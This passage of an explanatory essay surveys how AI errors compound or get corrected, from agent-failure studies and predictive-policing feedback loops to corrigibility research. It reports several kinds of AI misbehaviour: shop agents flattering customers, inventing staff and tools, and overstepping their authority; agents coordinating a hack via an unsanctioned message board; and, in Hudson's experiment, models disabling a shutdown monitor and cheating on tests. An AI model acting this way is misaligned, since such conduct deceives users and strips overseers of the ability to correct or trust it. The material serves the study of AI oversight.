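The contrast with Song and Cai's household agents arises partly because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which would usually exclude runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered. Their figures therefore don't measure how often agents correct themselves. An AI model annotated the runs, and no human has yet checked a sample of its annotations. Where earlier human labels existed, the model placed the original error within one step of them in 59% of cases. Their most useful finding may be that restoring the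 agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have made the same mistake again.

Planning is also central to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, for which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models. They measured a task's length by the number of actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. They then lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. This comes closer than METR's data to giving agents the same task at several lengths, although agents given joined tasks must also keep track of them all.

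Performance fell as tasks got longer, but there was no common breaking point. Agents controlling a simulated robot could break down when a task needed just three steps in sequence, while agents using websites could cope with that many. The causes of failure changed as well. In longer tasks, more failures came from bad plans and from forgetting earlier constraints, such as an instruction not to touch certain files. These mistakes affect many later steps at once, so a constant error rate per step would be a poor description of them. (An AI judge classified the failures, and it agreed well with human experts on a test set of 40 runs.)

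### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Quantity measured | Correction | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Share of a document that survives up to 100 edits | Absent; the AI never sees the original again | Damage accumulates, more slowly over time but without levelling off; most of it comes from rare large failures |
| Sinha and colleagues, models that answer directly | Chance of a new mistake at each turn | Absent; earlier mistakes stay in view | Each mistake makes further mistakes more likely |
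| Sinha and colleagues, models trained to reason first | Chance of a new mistake at each turn | Absent; earlier mistakes stay in view | Earlier mistakes have no visible effect on new ones |
| Dongre and colleagues | Difference between each reply and GPT-4.1's | Reminders of the goal in some runs | Roughly steady level over eight to ten turns; reminders usually lower it |
| Song and Cai | Gap between an agent's apparent beliefs and the true state | Present; agents see the results of their actions | Errors cluster; in household tasks, agents leave both wrong and right beliefs easily |
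| Wang and colleagues, failed runs | Where errors start and whether agents remove them | Evidence available in most runs but rarely used | Early errors persist until the run fails |
| Wang and colleagues, lengthened tasks | Success and causes of failure as tasks get longer | Present; agents see the results of their actions | More failures, with a growing share from planning and memory |

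## Feedback in systems already in use

In the experiments on long chains, errors reached later decisions through a document or a conversation. In public services and businesses, errors can also affect later decisions indirectly, by changing the data, people or rules the AI depends on. For example, if the city's AI turns down a new choir, nobody finds out how the choir would have spent the money. An updated AI can then learn only from the groups the old one funded.

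### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to estimate where crime will happen, and police use the estimates to decide where to patrol. Some of the records come from residents who call the police, and others come from officers on patrol, who discover crime only in the places they visit. The software's earlier estimates therefore affect the data used for its later ones.

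*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The proportion of black balls is both the software's estimate of B's share of crime and B's share of patrols. Ideally it would match B's true share of crime.

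Suppose that a patrol discovers a crime one time in ten in either area, but that A happens to have 60 crimes on record and B only 40. On average, the next 1,000 patrols discover 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, because A gets 600 of them. The records rise to 120 and 80, the same ratio as before, so the extra data only makes the wrong estimate look better supported. The final ratio depends largely on luck in the early patrols. If each area started with ten recorded crimes, B's long-run share of patrols would typically end up about 11 percentage points above or below half, and more data would not correct the imbalance.

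If the crime rates differ, the estimate runs away. Let a patrol discover a crime 10% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, so that B should get two-thirds of the patrols. Ignoring luck, the urn develops like this:

| Patrols so far | Records in A | Records in B | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,050 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 4,800 | 90 | 810 | 90% |
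| 19,800 | 190 | 3,610 | 95% |

B's share passes the correct value after about 250 patrols and keeps rising. The software in effect counts the difference in crime twice, since each patrol has more crime to find in B, and B also gets more patrols because of crime found there earlier.

Ensign and colleagues prove that the patrols eventually concentrate entirely on the area with more crime, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. But with those rates and ten records in each area, B's share would take about 13,400 patrols to reach 60%, or 37 years at one patrol a day, and early luck would matter far more than the difference in crime.

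Discarding old data speeds this up. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities were using at the time, learned only from recent records. If old records are dropped about as fast as new ones arrive, each new record has as much influence in the tenth year as in the first. The ratio between the two areas then grows geometrically until almost all the patrols go to one of them.

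Reports from residents limit how far the estimate drifts, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports have a tenth of the total weight and patrol discoveries the rest, B's share in the example levels off at about 91%. With equal weights it levels off at about 73%, and it settles at the correct 67% only if the software ignores discoveries altogether. Partial correction leaves a steady offset of this kind. These figures are correct only if residents of both areas report crime equally readily. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't, and in that case the reports pull the estimate towards a wrong value.

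### Reweighting the discoveries

The paper's remedy is to discard some discoveries, and a larger share of them in areas that get more patrols. If 80% of patrols go to B, the software ignores 80% of the crimes officers discover there and 20% of those they discover in A. In the example, 100 patrols discover 16 crimes in B and two in A. About 3.2 and 1.6 of these remain, which matches the true ratio of two to one. New records therefore pull B's share of patrols back from 80% towards two-thirds.

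Survey statisticians use a similar correction when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. They keep every answer but weight it in inverse proportion to that person's chance of being sampled. Neither version can help an area that no longer receives any patrols, because there are no discoveries there to adjust.

Ensign and colleagues tested the remedy in simulations of Oakland, California, using data and code from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, starting from 609 and 379 records. Estimates of drug use gave "true" rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn was updated with discoveries alone, that area's share moved towards 100%. With discoveries and reports weighted equally, the paper's formula gives that area about 60%.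 With the remedy, the simulated patrols settled around the correct share.

PredPol behaved less regularly than the urn model. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, its allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. When the researchers filtered its input in the same way, without changing the program, the allocations fluctuated around the correct value but were still noisy.

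Only the starting records in these simulations came from the police. The researchers simulated the patrols and later discoveries, and inferred the true crime rates from public health data. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the update rule does if police follow it, but much weaker evidence about any actual police force, where commanders may overrule the software and officers may record less than they see. Finding a runaway loop in real deployments would require an independent measure of crime in the areas police rarely visit, which police records don't provide.

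Ensign and colleagues mention the same gap in hiring, lending and parole, where an organisation learns how well someone did only after giving them the job, the loan or their release. An employer that wrongly rejects a whole group of applicants gets no data that would reveal the mistake. The feedback is then harmful even if it doesn't enlarge the error, because the error goes uncorrected.

### People and AI adjusting to each other

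An AI can also change the judgement of the people who are supposed to correct it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with the AI then became more biased themselves. The amplification was significantly greater than when people interacted with other people. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

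The Debrief reports that participants were less likely to follow the AI's judgements when the researchers presented those judgements as another person's. Interacting with an accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the AI's influence can also be beneficial.

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect" in which small errors of judgement grow into much larger ones. Whether the errors keep growing outside the laboratory depends on what happens after the first round of feedback. Suppose people lean towards one answer by some amount x, and an AI trained on their judgements exaggerates this to 1.5x. If people then move a fifth of the way towards the AI, their new lean is 0.8x + 0.2 × 1.5x, or 1.1x. If developers retrain the AI on the new judgements each time, the lean grows by 10% per round and doubles in about seven rounds.

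But if the developers leave the AI as it is, its bias stays at 1.5 times the original, and people's bias approaches that level without exceeding it. If people learn from the results of their decisions, so that a tenth of the bias disappears in each round, the feedback factor falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and the bias slowly shrinks. The experiments show that an AI can exaggerate a bias and that people can absorb it. We can't infer from them the feedback factor of a deployed system, which depends on how often developers retrain it, whose judgements they use, and how quickly people discover their mistakes.

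Later work supports parts of this loop. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. If an employer trained its next system on those hires, nearly all of the bias would carry over, even if the new system didn't exaggerate it. The paper also argues that models have some biases of their own, such as preferring text written by language models to text written by people. In the equation, such a bias would contribute to b, because it comes from the AI even when the human data are fair.

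Evidence from forecasting challenges the idea that people are picking up biases from AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the biases of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of question. If people were picking up the models' biases, the correlation between the two should have risen after the release of ChatGPT, but it fell from 0.87 to −0.28. The high early figure suggests that the models had inherited their biases from people.

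The paper still suggests that AI may entrench human biases by confirming what forecasters already believe. The fall in correlation it reports fits this poorly, because entrenched biases should have kept the correlation high. But a change in the mix of questions could explain the fall, so it isn't good evidence that people resist AI's influence either.

People may also reward the errors they ought to correct. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that leading chatbots often give flattering replies. These replies made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the chatbot and their preference for it. A developer who used those preferences to measure quality would correct the chatbot towards the wrong target. Dohnány and colleagues propose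 that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's tendencies until harmful beliefs take hold. Their framework is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens or how fast the beliefs grow.

### Shopkeepers that want to please

Since 2025, a few organisations have given AI agents continuing responsibility for a real business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people handled the physical work.

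Claudius had a bias towards giving customers what they asked for. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, handed out discount codes when people pressed it, and gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The conversation had changed the immediate decision but not the bias, so the correction would probably have needed repeating to keep working.

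More customers would not have averaged this bias out, because customers all push in the same direction, as do the clubs that appeal against their awards. The bias also appeared in other models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, run by agents based on six language models. All the agents were very eager to please, and none made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff.

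In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent as chief executive, partly to stop the discounts. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the new agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up all the revenue from a sale and a discount gave up only part. Much of the generosity had moved from discounts to refunds and store credits, so anyone who tracked only discounts would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked. Anthropic notes that the executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same underlying model.

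### Mistakes that build on earlier ones

Other errors in these shops grew from one decision to the next, with each decision following from an absurd rule the agent had already made. One of Andon Labs' agents announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and then agreed to sell $50 of future credit for $1. When a customer ordered a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, the agent let him pay the $1,000 he owed out of the credits he was buying. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

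By the agent's own estimate, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 of revenue. After someone questioned whether the offer was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Most of the apparent loss therefore never occurred. (Total sales from all seven machines were a little over $14,000.)

False statements grew in a similar way. When an employee asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, it invented a pricing team with four roles, and when he asked for names, it invented those too. Another agent claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, though Andon Labs had given it no such tool. When questioned further, it described how the tool worked, what it was called and what inputs it needed.

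The escalation was clearest in the agents' language, which Andon Labs found became more grandiose as they interacted with themselves and with one another. When staff were slow to process some refunds, an executive agent filled its notes with talk of an "empire" facing a nuclear payment crisis and created many pointless tasks. In extreme cases, agents stopped using their tools efficiently. At Anthropic, the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, until staff changed their instructions.

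The same thing happens in simulations. The Decoder describes an agent in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, that wrongly concluded that a supplier had defrauded it and then sent increasingly extreme legal threats.

Averages can hide runs that derail like this. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark's successor, which scores each model by its average over five runs, each simulating one year. If a tenth of a model's runs derail, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will.

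Some chains of errors end by themselves. In 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs and, when corrected, threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed that it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address and that it would deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. The episode ended after it wrote notes about a meeting, also invented, in which Anthropic's security team told it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not fully explain why this second false belief cancelled the effect of the first.

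### Who corrected the errors

People caught many of the most expensive mistakes before they took effect. At one site, someone copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The company still required a person to approve every purchase, so no order went out. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a million dollars. When Anthropic's agents were about to agree on a fixed price for a future purchase of onions, a staff member told them that US law bans such contracts.

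Redesign instead made the errors less likely. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item and could collect money before ordering. It also had instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices rose, its delivery estimates became longer and more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures among the changes that helped most.

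It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic also switched to newer models during this phase and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The remaining weaknesses were mostly in situations that the procedures didn't cover. For example, after hearing about thefts, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. The offer was outside its authority, and the wage was below California's minimum.

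The more recent businesses are larger but have similar problems. At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in April 2026, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven until staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also made a new error while trying to correct an earlier one. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

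These errors were easy to see because someone had to store the tomatoes. Their financial effect is less clear. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Those figures don't separate the cost of the agent's mistakes from the ordinary costs of opening a café.

Andon Labs has also limited the harm an error can do. An agent called Luna runs its shop in San Francisco and, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), chooses the products and sets the prices. But Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on how well Luna runs the shop. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That may be true, but Andon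 Labs' agents have a record of inventing such details.

### Many copies of one agent

If a business runs a hundred agents that are all copies of one model, they may all have the same bad idea and encourage one another, rather than ninety-nine of them showing good judgement that makes one agent's bad idea stand out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face. Many agents went wrong together, so their number did not give the protection it would have given if their errors had been independent.

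Such cases have two separate causes. Copies of a model tend to make similar errors even if they never communicate, and this is the correlation that experiments have measured. Communication adds feedback, because one agent's error becomes part of what the others read. Cutting off communication would remove the feedback but leave the shared tendencies. Using several different models might remove those tendencies, but the agents would still read each other's errors.

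### What the case reports leave out

Journalists are more likely to write about a Cybertruck for $1 than about crisps that an agent priced correctly. Errors that are corrected early, as when a barista cancels a bad order or an agent notices its own mistake before acting on it, may never be reported. The published cases therefore exaggerate how often errors continue unchecked, and they may understate how much human work keeps a business stable.

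The customers weren't typical either. Many worked at AI companies and enjoyed tricking the agents, which happened several times a day at most of Andon Labs' sites. This helps find weaknesses but is of little use for estimating error rates with ordinary shoppers. Andon Labs also took part in all of these real businesses, so the cases are not independent.

Most importantly, the reports on the shops contain no series of signed errors measured against a fixed reference. Weekly profit is a poor substitute because it also depends on demand, suppliers' prices and staff interventions. An operator could get much better data by recording, for a random sample of decisions, the signed error and whether anyone intervened. A few hundred such records would probably reveal a bias as large as Claudius's. To estimate the feedback factor, the operator would also have to leave some harmless errors uncorrected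 and see whether they grow.

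## Whether an AI that tries to do what its principals want corrects its own drift

In the shops and the café, people and fixed procedures did most of the correcting. An AI that tries to do what its principal wants might correct some of its errors unprompted, by looking for its own mistakes, reporting them and accepting repairs. Intent alignment would then itself produce mean reversion, and an AI that started out only roughly right would improve over time.

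### The basin of attraction

The best-known version of this argument is Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. (Other writers use the word more narrowly, for an AI that lets people switch it off or change it.)

The argument is easiest to follow for AIs that help to build their successors. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted picture of what its overseer wants would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want its understanding to improve. Many different imperfect AIs would therefore move towards what the overseer wants. Christiano calls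 this range of starting points a basin of attraction, and developers would only have to build an AI that starts somewhere inside it.

Suppose the city's AI wrongly believes that the council wants sports clubs to get an extra €100. If it designs the next version to share its own view of a good award, the next version will also add the €100. If it instead designs the next version to give the council what the council wants, it has a reason to check its belief with the council first.

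For this to work, the AI has to care about the overseer's actual preferences, including the preference for being able to correct it. Christiano thinks an AI that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term values is much less safe, because even a slight difference in values could turn it into an adversary. The overseer's wish to be able to correct the AI also has to be easier to learn than most of what people want. He finds this plausible, because an AI doesn't need a detailed model of someone to predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button. Drift has to stay small enough that the AI remains corrigible. Finally, someone has to be able to find and repair the errors, which Christiano discusses much less.

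Christiano calls his account "not at all formal". He also grants that an AI could learn corrigibility imperfectly, so learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures of learning.

### The wish for correction and the feedback factor

In the equation, x can stand for the error in the AI's understanding of what the council wants, and t can count awards or generations of AI. An AI that keeps its understanding unchanged has a feedback factor of 1. If the AI wants its errors corrected, and this leads to a share k of the error being removed at each step, the factor falls below 1 and the error settles around the steady offset, b/k.

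But the wish is only one of the things that determine k. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of noticing an error at each step, reports 90% of the errors it notices, and repairs remove half of a reported error on average. Then k is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.09, and a bias of €10 leads to a steady offset of €111. If the AI becomes willing to report every error it notices, the offset falls only to €100. If it instead becomes twice as likely to notice errors, the offset falls to €56. Some willingness is essential, because an AI that reports nothing contributes no correction, but once an AI is mostly willing, its ability to detect errors matters more.

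### Goals that accept updates

An AI may not be willing to be corrected either, because almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being changed or switched off. If it is switched off or starts pursuing something else, it is less likely to achieve its original goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to remove this incentive.

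In Hudson's example, an AI must cross a tile to reach its target, and the tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request. By default, the AI ignores the request. If the designers forbid ignoring it, the AI makes a detour to press a button that disables such requests. If they reward the AI for shutting down, it loops back over the tile to trigger more requests.

Hudson's solution begins by letting the AI refuse any update at no cost, which makes the detour a waste of time. The designers then score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the AI refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse. They add a small bonus for accepting. Suppose that, with updates refused, going straight to the target is worth 10 and making the detour is worth 8. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

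| Action | Refuses updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target | 10 | 10.1 |
| Presses the button first | 8 | 8.1 |

The AI's best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any request to shut down. It receives its score when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, and gives no weight to later scores, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal. Hudson proves that this arrangement doesn't reduce performance before the first request for an update arrives, provided that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation and that an action has the same results whichever goal the AI has.

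Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time if their stated goal was to pass the tests, and 1.0% of the time with the transformed goal. But the rate of cheating was higher with the transformed goal, at 92.2% compared with 87.0%.

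This is how the method should work, since it changes whether an AI accepts correction and leaves the rest of its goal alone. In the equation, it makes a positive k possible without reducing b. The AI doesn't look for its own errors, so this falls well short of what Christiano has in mind. Detection was also unusually easy in the experiment, because the monitor caught practically all the cheating. The researchers only described the new goal in a prompt, so we don't yet know how well a model would learn it in training.

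Hudson points out that an AI could do a lot of damage before anyone requests an update, and that whoever controls the update channel could use it for private ends.

### When the principal is mistaken

Even a perfectly corrigible AI corrects itself towards what its overseer wants, which may not be what the overseer would want on reflection. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) gives examples of how the two can differ. People may put too much weight on a current ideology, prefer advisers who confirm what they already believe, or make innocent mistakes in situations that only powerful AI makes possible. Like an auditor's measurement bias, these errors shift the target towards which the AI is corrected.

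Dai then argues that the overseer and the AI could arrive at good values together only if there were a broad basin around human values as well as around corrigibility. But if human values have such a basin, Dai concludes, an AI that tries to learn them directly could also start with an imperfect version and still converge on them, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

The problem gets worse if the AI also influences the overseer. Let x be the AI's error and y the council's, both measured from what the council would want on full reflection. At each award, the AI closes a tenth of the gap between itself and the council and adds its usual bias of €10. The council, which is gradually getting used to the AI's awards, closes 2% of the gap from its side:

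x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1·(x(t) − y(t)) + 10

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.02·(x(t) − y(t))

The gap settles at about €83, because at that size the two adjustments together remove €10 per award. From then on the gap looks stable, but both sides drift upwards by about €1.67 per award. After a thousand awards, the council's own view of the right amount is about €1,650 too high.

But if the council also removes 1% of its own error at each award, for example by reading old cases without the AI's help, its error levels off at €200 and the AI's at €300. The AI is equally corrigible in both versions, so whether the error stays bounded depends on whether the council can improve its judgement independently of the AI.

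One reply to Dai suggests that the basin is very thin in some directions and thick in others. Careful people might stay inside it by using their best current methods of reasoning to look for mistakes in those methods, as long as they remove mistakes faster than they introduce them. However, when errors are linked, a single growing combination of them is enough to make the system unstable, even if the basin is thick in most directions. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. By his own generous estimate in 2022, the equivalent of three people worked full time on how philosophical reasoning, or people's preferences about their own values, bear on AI risk.

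Another commenter argued that the main benefit of corrigibility is that it avoids making wrong values permanent. An AI that tried to learn the right values might lock in its best guess, while a corrigible AI would leave people free to change their minds. Dai answered that people who don't want to hear arguments against their beliefs could get stuck with wrong values anyway. Dai added that with an AI that learns values, developers might at least be able to inspect what it had learned and see that it wasn't safe.

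The process could also have several end points. Without new bias or independent reflection, the council and the AI in the example stop wherever they happen to meet. A third commenter asked whether a series of steps that each seemed reasonable to people at the time could lead to a stable society that people today would be right to reject. Nobody in the discussion had a good way to rule this out.

### Errors that nobody can detect

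Correction also requires that someone can find the errors. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that developers will quickly fix the problems they can see and then have nothing left to guide them. He compares their task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can be tested only on a lake. The builders would find leaks on the lake, but not weaknesses that appear only under the stress of a storm. Shipbuilders can allow for these weaknesses because they can estimate the forces involved and test each component separately. Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable understanding of how an AI's aims will change once it has learned from long experience, gained many more options and helped to redesign itself.

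A corrigible AI may not be much help in correcting its own drift, because it too can only guess how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met. For example, it might follow the council's wishes out of something like habit, then stop once it examines that habit. Until then, it would have no problem to report. Developers who see a worrying sign can train the AI not to show it, but they may not know whether the training also removed the cause.

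Suppose €9 of the city's €10 bias is visible to the auditor and €1 isn't. She removes a tenth of the visible error at each step, so that part settles at €90. The invisible part grows by €1 per award and reaches €1,000 after a thousand awards, while she still records a steady €90. If she instead overlooked a random tenth of the error each time, she would eventually find everything, and the offset would settle at only about €111. Imperfect detection is therefore tolerable unless it always misses the same errors.

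The feedback factor may also change. Christiano's AI manages its drift unless the drift grows large enough to disrupt its corrigibility, so his basin resembles the loop with the capped auditor, which was stable only for small errors. Gillen worries that new conditions could disrupt corrigibility even when the error is small. If the factor were 0.9 in tests and 1.05 afterwards, an average error that had settled at €100 would reach about €3,200 after 50 more awards, and no amount of testing under the old conditions would have revealed this.

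In the comments, one reader asked why the AI couldn't notice such problems as they arose and report them. The reader compared this to losing religious faith, which people often do in stages, with doubts long before they stop believing. Gillen accepted the comparison and agreed that overseers might sometimes catch such a change, but he expects many changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. Another reader argued that correction would continue because more capable AIs would do more of it themselves. Gillen replied that some nearly aligned AIs would fix themselves, but that the important flaws are those an AI would see no reason to fix even after thinking them through.

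He concludes that this way of developing AI is almost certain to fail. This conclusion is much harder to establish than the claim that tests can miss errors. He made his estimate by imagining many flaws that could survive testing and judging roughly how likely each is, and he acknowledges that deliberately searching for flaws may exaggerate the risk. Still, developers can't use the absence of visible errors as evidence that the invisible ones are small.

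Max Harms, who proposed in 2024 that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal, has since accepted much of this criticism. His proposal relied on near misses being recoverable. He now thinks the image of a basin hides a difficulty, because an AI can behave almost corrigibly while its design is far from corrigible. Removing the last small error might then require a completely different kind of AI, and such a large change could introduce worse errors. An auditor can correct an award that is €500 too high in steps of €50, but nobody knows how to correct an AI's misunderstanding in small steps like this.

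Harms also found a serious mistake in his mathematical definition of the goal. The definition would have rewarded an AI for making the world as bad as possible whenever people's actions matched their values. None of the researchers who had read his work seem to have noticed the mistake. He still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole, partly because it is simpler.

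### Institutions that depend on people

The principal can also be a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, markets and culture serve people's interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

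Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI does what its instructions require. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and cooperative. "Rentier states", which rely on oil revenue, have less reason to do so and are often less responsive to their citizens. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and businesses make what people want because people earn wages to spend. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, since those that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them. All of these checks weaken if AI takes over most of the work.

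Kulveit and colleagues don't express this in an equation, but one interpretation is that delegation lowers the correction strength k. Suppose the city's k of 0.1 is the sum of three checks. Officials who query odd-looking awards remove 5% of the error at each step, clubs whose cooperation the council needs remove 3%, and voters remove 2%. If an AI replaces the officials, k falls to 0.05 and the steady offset doubles to €200. If the council also stops needing the clubs, only the voters are left, and the offset rises to €500 even though the elections haven't changed.

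If k falls to 0.01 the offset is €1,000, and at zero there is no bound. The average error takes a while to reveal the difference:

| Awards since the change | k stays at 0.1 | k falls to 0.01 | k falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €100 | €186 | €200 |
| 100 | €100 | €671 | €1,100 |
| 1,000 | €100 | €1,000 | €10,100 |

With noise of €1,000 per award, nobody would notice anything after ten awards. Real institutions are even harder to monitor because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, there is often no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

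Correction per decision can also weaken when the AI makes decisions more often, even if no one becomes less careful. If auditors remove a tenth of the error each day and the AI makes one award a day, k is 0.1. If the AI makes ten awards a day and the auditors work as before, k is only about 0.01.

Repairing one check may damage another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that taxes AI profits and distributes the money to people who have lost their jobs. This helps with the economic problem, but it makes citizens dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Similarly, a choir that gets all its income from the council may hesitate to complain.

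According to the paper, AIs may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, for example when a company profits from something harmful. That would increase b, so a lower k captures only part of the argument.

### Whether aligned AIs would strengthen correction

Several critics of the paper expect the opposite. They argued, in an online discussion with some of its authors, that people whose AIs really served them would be better at noticing and correcting such a drift. Anyone who feared losing influence could ask an AI what was likely to happen and what to do about it. Shareholders, board members and politicians would have selfish reasons to ask, so this wouldn't require society as a whole to coordinate.

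AI could also remove the mismatch in speed. If AI auditors can check ten awards a day as thoroughly as people used to check one, k stays at 0.1. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the competition. This is probably the best reason to think that delegation doesn't have to weaken correction. But AI auditors tend to share the errors of the AIs they audit, and errors that both miss would keep growing.

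The authors who joined the discussion doubted that people would be able to wait for advice and think it over. One of them imagined two competing teams of people and AIs. The first tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the second adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. He expected the first team to win and its people to lose control in the process. A critic replied that the second team's AI could compete just as hard and let its people decide how to use what it gained. The critic thought that making sure the AI was trustworthy would take extra work, but mostly only once. The author thought it would keep taking a lot of work.

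Much of the disagreement depends on that difference. If caution uses up a tenth of the second team's resources once, and the two teams otherwise grow equally fast, the second team keeps 90% of what it would have had. If caution uses up 1% every month, the team has about 30% of what it would have had after ten years, and it is increasingly tempted to drop the condition.

The authors also doubted that AIs would serve individuals. Companies and governments develop and deploy most of them, and even chief executives and prime ministers have limited control over the institutions they lead. An AI loyal to a government might decline to help a citizen reform it.

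Other commenters questioned whether people would take good advice. If someone prefers not to examine a cherished belief, their AI may respect that preference. The AI is then aligned with its user in one sense, but k for that belief is zero. Some problems also require nearly everyone to act. If half of the relevant leaders let their AIs negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

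Both sides made concessions. One author accepted that aligning AIs with their designers' intentions might be enough, and thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. Neither side had measured how correction changes when an institution hands its decisions to AI, so the numbers in the grant example illustrate the disagreement but can't settle it.

The critics mostly defended the claim that some people would keep control, and accepted that power might become very concentrated. Correction could then be strong but directed toward what those few people want.
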